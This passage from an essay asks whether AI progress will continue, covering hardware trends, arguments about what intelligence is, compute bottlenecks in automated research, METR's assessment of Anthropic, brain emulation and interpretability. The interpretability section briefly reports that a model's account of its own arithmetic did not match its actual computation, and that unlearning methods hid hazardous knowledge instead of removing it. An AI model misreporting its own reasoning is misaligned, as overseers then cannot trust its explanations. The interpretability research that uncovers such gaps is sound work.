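| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Power (watts) | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 300 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
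| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

Between the V100 and the B200, speed rose 18-fold and energy efficiency more than fivefold, without shorter number formats. Even if a B200 cost 5.5 times as much as a V100, it would do more than three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, so performance per dollar did not peak in 2018. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds a similar trend in 32-bit and 16-bit performance, with further gains from shorter formats and tensor cores.

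The table also contains some support for Dettmers. The B200 is two large pieces of silicon joined together, and each piece is only about 14% faster than an H100. Much of the increase in each chip's speed came from more silicon and electricity. A threefold gain per dollar over seven years is only about 18% a year, far below the 49% in Epoch AI's trend.

Dettmers wrote that the last generation of significant improvements had essentially passed. Nvidia had already announced its next chip, Rubin, and formally launched it a month later, in January 2026. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin trains models in 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the B200's generation and has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. Dettmers had allowed for better memory, but a gain of this size is hard to call insignificant.

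Performance per dollar depends on prices as well as technology. Epoch AI reports that Google's TPU v6e chip offers better value than the average chip sold, because most spending goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin. Stronger competition could therefore make compute cheaper even if no chip improved. However, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price, so it overstates the gain for buyers who also pay for electricity and cooling, unless efficiency improves just as quickly.

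Hardware is also only one reason AI gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year because of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. If hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, most of the fall comes from algorithms and economic forces. Prices would therefore keep falling, though more slowly, if chip development stopped completely.

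### Whether training runs can keep growing

Dettmers is on firmer ground about cost. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, spending on the largest runs has to grow by a factor of

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 a year,

unless developers train for longer or use their chips more fully. After four years, a run that once cost $100 million would have a successor costing about $13 billion. Nobody can keep that up for long.

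Developers already had to spend exponentially more on training before 2025, because chips have improved far more slowly since 2020 than training compute has grown. Dettmers's claim that better GPUs used to cancel out the rising cost is wrong for this period. Training compute can keep growing until investors stop paying or power and construction fall behind, and a slowdown in chip design would only bring that date forward.

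His forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs out between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year. That month the research firm SemiAnalysis described the American data-centre build-out as largely locked in for 2027 and less secure for 2028. It named a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk, which is a political obstacle rather than a limit of silicon.

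Dettmers also suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI progress. That suggestion has not held up well, because the 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list, including the proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, are well beyond what models could do when he wrote the essay.

### An earlier forecast

Dettmers (2015) had already predicted a hardware barrier in a blog post comparing the brain with deep learning. He estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ on a benchmark chosen to resemble practical work, so computers would need about 21 more doublings to catch up. He estimated that this would happen in 2037 if progress followed Moore's law, in 2053 at the average pace of the previous 60 years, and in 2078 if slow networks held it back. He thought 2078 was the most realistic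 date and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

In raw arithmetic, machines are far ahead of that schedule. About 480,000 B200 chips would reach Dettmers's figure in 16-bit operations. In 4-bit operations, it would take about 120,000, which is close to the size of the clusters Fu described in 2025. But these are peak speeds at low precision, which is an easier test than the one Dettmers set. He was counting practical speed on a task limited by memory and networks.

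More importantly, the brain's operation count turned out to be a poor guide to what AI needs. Dettmers reached 10²¹ by treating each neuron as a small neural network and multiplying together its synapses, branches and recent time steps. This probably counts many interactions that never happen, since a synapse mainly affects the branch it sits on. He also called it "rather arrogant" to expect algorithms to need less computation than the brain. By his estimate, one brain performs as many operations in six days as the whole training run of Grok 4, yet six days is not enough for a person to learn even one of the languages such models can write.

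## The case that intelligence is not one quantity, or not what is scarce

Even if computing power keeps growing, the benefits may be small. Some critics think intelligence is a bundle of skills, each suited to a particular environment, so "more intelligence" has no clear meaning. Others accept that machines can become more intelligent but think results in science and industry depend mostly on other things, such as experiments, factories and time. Either criticism could be right even if the other is wrong.

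Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute described the mantra of AI as "Scale is all you need". Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, quotes them in a Bloomberg column that News India Times reprinted in 2026. He thinks hopes and fears about AI also rest on an unspoken assumption that intelligence is all you need.

### Skills without a common scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, people higher up and future machines above them. Biologists abandoned a similar ladder of evolution because every living species has come through the same three billion years of successful reproduction. Kelly doubts that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several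 thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but people are much better at most other things.

Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also thinks no mind could be best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another, as with a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a related argument the same year in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He held that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it is built for a body with hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He added that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence, which suggests that much of it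 comes from culture. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

MIRI answers that people use their general ability to learn when their inborn skills don't fit. They drive cars and fly aeroplanes, although evolution didn't prepare them for either, and with a console and some practice they could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot. Wild children show that human brains need other people to develop, but evolution had no reason to build brains that could do without them. A designed system might not share that need. AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days, without any human games, to play Go far better than any human.

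In 2017 Chollet had good reason to call AI highly specialised, since AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. That description fits less well now that a single language model can write programs, translate and prove theorems.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Chollet thought that a family of mathematical results, the no-free-lunch theorems, had already ruled out general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns a program that searches a finite list for the best option and can learn an option's score only by testing it. All search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the options, so a clever method does no better than testing the options in random order.

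A version about prediction is easy to check by hand. Suppose someone sees two coin flips and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips, and each opening pair appears in two of them, once followed by heads and once by tails. Every rule for guessing, however sophisticated, is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases. Every rule is also right in half the cases for longer sequences, because the full list contains each continuation equally often.

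Chollet therefore stated the theorem correctly when he wrote that no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. But almost all of those problems have no pattern to find. Of all possible sequences of 1,000 coin flips, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. A person's guesses, averaged over all possible problems, would also do no better than chance, yet people predict the world they live in quite well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it an unpromising basis for any claim about the limits of AI.

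What matters is how well a method does in worlds that have some structure. MIRI illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads 5/6, leaving a 1/6 chance of tails. The rule starts by favoring neither side, and the flips then shift its estimate.

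We can score a predictor by counting the bits needed to record the flips with its help. An outcome to which the predictor gave a probability above one half takes less than one bit to record, and a less likely outcome takes more. The table shows the average number of bits for 1,000 flips.

| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
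| Always gives heads a 50% chance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always gives heads a 73% chance | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 371 | 1,004 |

The 73% specialist does slightly better than Laplace's rule on the coin that suits it, and far worse on the others. When the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn, Laplace's rule loses only four bits in a thousand because of its generality. So a general method does lose somewhere, as the theorems require, but that loss can be very small, and the method can gain a great deal wherever there is a pattern.

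Laplace's rule is not the most general predictor either. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, its estimate stays near 50%, while a person soon sees the pattern. MIRI therefore describes a rough order of generality, from the specialist to Laplace's rule, then a human, then the ideal prediction method that AIXI uses. The order depends on the assumption that simple patterns are common, which is also why the Legg-Hutter score gives simple tasks more weight. Chollet was right that intelligence makes sense only relative to some set of problems, but that set can be very broad. Human abilities, for example, were general enough to work on the Moon.

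### Beating people one skill at a time

Kelly's objection doesn't depend on the theorems, and he is right that no agreed scale ranks a squirrel against an octopus. But some comparisons don't need a scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it is more intelligent however anyone weights the tasks. The weights matter only when each system is better at some tasks, as with a chess specialist and a general learner. A machine that was better than people at every cognitive skill would therefore be more intelligent than people, even if nobody could say by how much.

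Whether such a machine is possible depends on whether each skill can go beyond the human level. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argues that we should assume by default that it can, for much the same reason that Chalmers gave for intelligence as a whole: evolution is unlikely to have stopped exactly at the maximum. Other readers offered two kinds of exception. Some problems stay hard for any reasoner, such as picking the winning ticket in a fair lottery. In other skills, such as addition, people have already reached the ceiling, so a spreadsheet can be faster but can't get a more correct answer. Neither kind of exception is much evidence about skills such as designing experiments or writing software, where people clearly differ and nobody seems close to perfect.

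Kelly's point about trade-offs is stronger when resources are fixed. Each blade added to a pocket knife leaves less room for the others, but a workshop can hold a full-sized version of every tool. Similarly, a system with a thousand times more compute could outperform a smaller one at two skills, even if those skills compete for resources in the smaller system. It could also pass part of a task to a specialised program, as language models already do with calculators and chess engines.

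Kelly also concedes more than his title suggests. He lists possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, including one just like a human mind but faster, which he calls the easiest to imagine, and one made up of millions of simpler minds working together. He prefers to call them different rather than superhuman, but the label makes little difference to what they could do.

A single number can be useful even if it doesn't measure one underlying quantity. Psychologists use a number called *g* to summarise how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. As another reader of Astral Codex Ten points out, anyone can accept these correlations without believing in an underlying essence of intelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly combines AI models' results on many tests into one number. It works only if the results mostly rise together, and it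 doesn't measure skills that the tests leave out.

### Thinking as one part of the work

Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". Mukunda's main example against it is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory brought together some of the world's best physicists, but the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that it accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb required scientists but could not have been built with "only scientists".

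If the physicists at Los Alamos had worked for nothing, the bomb would have cost 4% less. But better thinking could have saved more than that, because a better method of producing uranium would have reduced the 80% spent on production. Modern plants enrich uranium with centrifuges, which need a small fraction of the electricity that the main wartime method used. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but abandoned them. More intelligence might have made them work sooner, though engineers would still have had to build and test them.

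The general form of Mukunda's objection is Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s) times faster.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over six years, so it would be less than 1.7 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from spending less time on experiments.

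Experiments on living things are especially slow. Mukunda points out that AI has changed mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, where data is plentiful and errors are found quickly. A cancer treatment may take years to show whether it works. Go was easy in this respect because AlphaGo Zero could play complete games inside a computer at any time. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms precisely enough over long periods to replace experiments, and they add that chemical reactions can't be hurried.

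The length of this delay depends on how many experiments a project needs and how many must be done in sequence. A more intelligent researcher could choose better experiments, run more of them at once and give up on hopeless ideas sooner. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might raise the proportion of successes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That tenfold acceleration would be enormous, but it is far smaller than the 10,000-fold speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares think machines could have over brains. Amodei is therefore already assuming that something other than thought limits the pace of progress.

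Factories and power stations are also slow to build, as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), her reply to an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner had forecast a computing cluster using 10 gigawatts by 2028 and one using 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred typical power plants, by 2030. Robots would then build factories that made more robots. Hossenfelder replies that greatly expanding production of one advanced product requires expanding production of all its components, and of the materials and machines needed to make them. People also have to approve the plans and move things around, which they do slowly. The physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million on a plan for its next collider before building anything. She expects a robot revolution to take decades.

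Hossenfelder thinks that AI will soon outsmart humans and that it could make real discoveries without new experiments, by drawing on a scientific literature too large for anyone to read in full. It might find that a drug that failed against one disease could work against another, or that a solution to a mathematical problem already exists in a different field. Her objection was about how long construction takes, and a power station can't be built overnight however much money is available. Money has come faster than her argument might suggest, though. By Mukunda's figures, four American technology companies expect to spend roughly $760 billion on capital projects in 2026.

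### Whether chips limit automated research

*Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), published by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports a podcast interview in which Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, rejects the view that recursive self-improvement could be very fast. That view rests on the idea that AI research might escape these delays because its experiments run on computers. McGrew says the usual argument is that automating 50% of researchers' work would double the pace of progress, automating 90% would make it ten times faster, and automating 99% a hundred times faster. These figures follow from Amdahl's law if the machines are infinitely fast and research consists only of researchers' work.

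McGrew says that when he ran OpenAI's research in 2024, the limit was the supply, location and networking of graphics chips, rather than the number of researchers. He estimates that AI companies now get about 35% of the discoveries they could get from their chips, and that full automation might raise this to 90%. He compares that gain, a factor of about 2.6, to the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's later reasoning models. It would happen only once, because going from 90% to 99% would add only another tenth, and further progress would again have to wait for more chips. McGrew now runs a company that automates factories, so he has a commercial interest in the view that the physical world is the bottleneck.

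His estimate treats the best possible use of a chip as fixed. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute experiments need, so artificial researchers could make more discoveries with the same chips by improving those algorithms. Whether they could do this fast enough depends on how far thinking can replace compute in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), whom Genewein and colleagues cite, address this question when they analyze whether compute bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion.

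Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research output Y is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here L is the amount of thinking, C is the compute available for experiments, and both start at 1. The formula gives them equal importance, which is an assumption made for simplicity. If L rises a thousandfold and C stays the same, output depends heavily on σ:

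| Elasticity σ | How the inputs relate | Output with 1,000 times more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every idea needs a fixed amount of compute | 1 |
| 0.5 | Thinking can replace a little compute | 2.0 |
| 1 | Each doubling of thinking raises output by the same percentage | 32 |
| 2 | Thinking replaces compute easily | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many artificial researchers could only double the output, but if it is 2, the number of chips would hardly hold them back. Coding raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, considers the case in which the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code.

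Research also gets harder as a field matures. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues compare this with how long it would take to increase the number of artificial researchers. A company might run 20 times more of them within hours by moving compute from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase would take 15 months.

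Genewein and colleagues say this increase would come at the same cost, but note that their growth rate includes higher spending on hardware. Without the extra spending, the increase would take about two years, which is still much faster than training human scientists. But artificial researchers need experiments too, and chips that run researchers can't run experiments at the same time. Faster progress would also use up the easy discoveries sooner, making further research harder. Mukunda cites a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought that allows for these falling returns. In that model, there is still a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of progress into one.

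### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

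The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too steep. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on other work may have been slower.

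METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. If so, more thinking can speed up AI research even when compute grows no faster than before, and σ is above zero.

The value of σ may not be far above zero. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. In the formula above, 12 times as much thinking raises output by a factor of 1.85 if σ is 0.5, which is close to the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. If σ is 1, the factor is about 3.5. This check is rough because, according to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

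McGrew's argument would also predict a doubling for a while. If AI is helping Anthropic use its chips better, progress will speed up until there is little left to gain and then slow down again. If AI is also finding algorithms that reduce the compute each experiment needs, the acceleration could continue. One year of data isn't enough to tell which is happening. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this finding.

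Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. According to thezvi, the cuts include METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks. That part would help most in judging whether McGrew is right.

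## Whether intelligence must be understood before it can be scaled

I. J. Good expected people to understand intelligence first, then build a working machine, then build better ones. Developers of today's leading systems instead train a network until it performs well, and researchers try afterwards to find out how it does so.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on the study of neural networks, compares them to steam engines, which ran for a long time before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the theory of its limits in 1824. By that theory, an engine running between steam at 373 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/373, or about 20%, of its heat into work. Early engines converted around 1%. Builders improved them for a century without the theory, but could not know how much more improvement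 was possible.

### Recipe, scale and mechanism

People who disagree about whether anyone understands AI often have different kinds of understanding in mind.

- **Understanding the recipe** means knowing the steps that produce a trained model: its design, its data and the rule that adjusts its parameters.
- **Understanding scale** means being able to predict how performance will change when the same recipe gets more compute, parameters or data.
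- **Understanding the mechanism** means knowing what a trained model computes when it answers a question, well enough to predict its answers in new cases.

Developers know the recipe because they wrote it. Its central step is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and predicts a number y by multiplying another number x by w. The training example is x = 2 and y = 6, and w starts at 1. The model predicts 2, so its squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is

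4 × (2w − 6) = −16.

The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the error. If the rule raises w by 0.05 times the size of the slope, w becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The next two steps take w to 2.28 and then 2.57, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3.

Training a language model repeats this step for billions or trillions of parameters, and the error measures how badly the model predicted the next token. Anyone can see why 3 is the right value for a single parameter, but when there are a trillion, the procedure finds values that work without producing an explanation of why. Developers also improve the training recipe largely by trial and error. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains from better algorithms to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

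Researchers only partly understand how scale affects performance. Scaling laws have predicted performance well over a limited range, but Genewein and colleagues note that simple ones sometimes break down. They also think nobody can say definitively whether abilities will grow linearly or exponentially as effective compute grows. Researchers understand the underlying mechanism even less, and only in fragments.

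Developers have already scaled a useful kind of intelligence without being able to explain it, because they don't need to know the mechanism to run the same recipe again with ten times more compute. People still disagree about whether developers could have done better by understanding intelligence first, and how far they can go without understanding it.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that trying to build human understanding into AI systems has held the field back. He observes that researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a program. But compute keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one soon after the project ends.

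He gives four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- In Go, programmers spent years on ways to avoid searching, and then search combined with learning from self-play did far better.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won out over programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.
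- In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or particular shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for.

The growth rates given earlier show how quickly a hand-built advantage can disappear. Suppose adding expert knowledge to a program improves it as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, a rival without that knowledge catches up in less than six years. If the rival's developers increase training compute fivefold a year, as leading laboratories have, it catches up in about 17 months. The expert knowledge could still be useful, since the rival could add it too. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that such knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

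The historical record supports Sutton's claim less clearly than his summary suggests. Grandmasters helped the Deep Blue team judge positions, so the program combined search with a good deal of chess knowledge. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks still have convolution built in, which applies the same detector at every position in an image because an object stays the same wherever it appears. Some general knowledge about a problem evidently does scale, but detailed knowledge of how experts think they solve it has fared badly.

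Sutton's argument also depends on compute getting cheaper, which he calls the ultimate reason for the lesson. If Dettmers were right that hardware has almost stopped improving, the assumption that compute is fixed would become roughly true, and clever design would matter more again.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton does not argue against studying a system once it is trained. But he does hold that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right about this complexity, both brains and large networks will be very hard to explain.

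### Copying a brain

Brain emulation might produce an intelligent machine without anyone knowing why it is intelligent. Researchers would record a brain's structure in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. They would still need to know which details they could leave out.

The usual starting point is a connectome, a complete diagram of which neurons connect to which. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant (2026), describes how researchers make one. They set the brain in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Neural networks then trace every fibre through thousands of images, and people correct the places where the software has joined two cells or cut one short.

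In 2024, the FlyWire project completed a connectome for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal. Earlier complete maps covered only a worm with 302 neurons and a fruit-fly larva. A group led by Kristin Scott at Berkeley, with Philip Shiu as first author, turned the new map into a working model in three steps:

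1. Each simulated neuron adds up the current it receives, some of which leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets to zero.
2. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. A separate AI model's guess at the chemical each neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the next one.
3. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and electrical resistance, because nobody can measure these for each cell.

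When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar, activity spread through the network to a motor neuron called MN9, which extends the fly's proboscis. A real fly makes the same movement when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons along this path would trigger the movement without any sugar. The group tested such predictions in living flies by activating the neurons with light, and some but not all of them were correct.

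That result is striking for a model in which all neurons are alike, and it suggests that the wiring accounts for much of the feeding reflex. But this reflex crosses only a few synapses. The connectome doesn't include how strong each contact is, how learning changes it, or how the brain responds to chemicals such as octopamine, so we can learn little from the result about memory or about behaviour that depends on the animal's state.

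Later demonstrations look more impressive than they are. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself, turns towards a smell and feeds, and said it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. In September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, and within days programmers had connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) checked the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

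In the version that plays the shooting game Doom, the programmer Alex Wormuth chose which neurons control which commands. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, damage in the game stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections. Wormuth warns that he has no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer.

Work on mammals has so far covered a small piece of the mouse brain. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos. A related model predicts how such neurons respond to new videos and to kinds of image absent from its training data. Its makers trained it on recorded activity instead of assembling it from the wiring, so they too had a working model before they studied it.

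| Brain or region | Neurons | Synapses | What a model has reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | About 50 million | The path from tasting sugar to extending the proboscis |
| Male fruit fly, central nervous system (2026) | Over 166,000 | About 125 million | Activity that programmers linked to game controls |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (2025) | About 84,000 | About 500 million | Responses to new videos, learned from recordings |
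| Human, whole brain (no map) | 86 billion | Roughly 100 trillion | Nothing comparable |

Synapse counts depend on the counting method. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* puts the male fly's total at about 125 million, while IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* puts it at more than 300 million. One output site on a fly neuron usually contacts several other cells, which may explain some of the difference.

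A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. PlayGround.ru reports that checking the fly map took 44 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, checking a human map would take about 23 million. Better AI should reduce that greatly, but the map would still lack information about how each neuron and synapse behaves. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) names fish and mice as Google's next targets.

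### What researchers can explain inside large models

Researchers who study artificial networks have none of these measurement problems. A model's parameter file is in effect a complete connectome that gives the exact strength of every connection, and anyone who has it can record all the network's activity and rerun any moment. Yet large models remain mostly unexplained, which suggests that even a perfect map of a human brain would not by itself explain human intelligence.

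The field that tries to explain them is mechanistic interpretability. One of its clearest results comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, used it to find which internal features led to the answer, and then checked their account by changing those features in the original. They found two pathways working in parallel:

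1. One pathway estimates the size of the total. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives something near 92.
2. The other works out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5.
3. Later parts of the model combine the two. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Nobody programmed this method, and it isn't the one taught in schools. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it gave the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong even for simple arithmetic. The researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

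Neural networks are hard to understand partly because a single artificial neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses each neuron for several concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with three neurons: the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". In 2023, researchers began to separate such combinations by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. By 2025, enthusiasm had faded. Different teams got different maps of the same model, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and the technique generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie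 detection.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for complete understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited an Anthropic study in which pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction worked better than more complex techniques.

Optimism returned in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for its most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes that many such neurons have one function that people had overlooked, in this case detecting a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the idea holds up on other images, since the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's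 shell.

In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is about 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *I Can See Everything*, a post by thezvi, cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

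Other work supports the narrower claim that neurons are a reasonable unit to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a small number of neurons can describe a model's computation about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

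Labelling each neuron still falls far short of explaining the model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron's main function is a small part of what it contributes. Nanda worries about combinations of neurons, since one that detects pointed objects could do something quite different when it fires together with another. Even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons.

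Partial understanding is already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped them show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge had hidden it instead of removing it. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a tool that reads out concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning, even when they don't appear in its answer.

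### What scaling will produce

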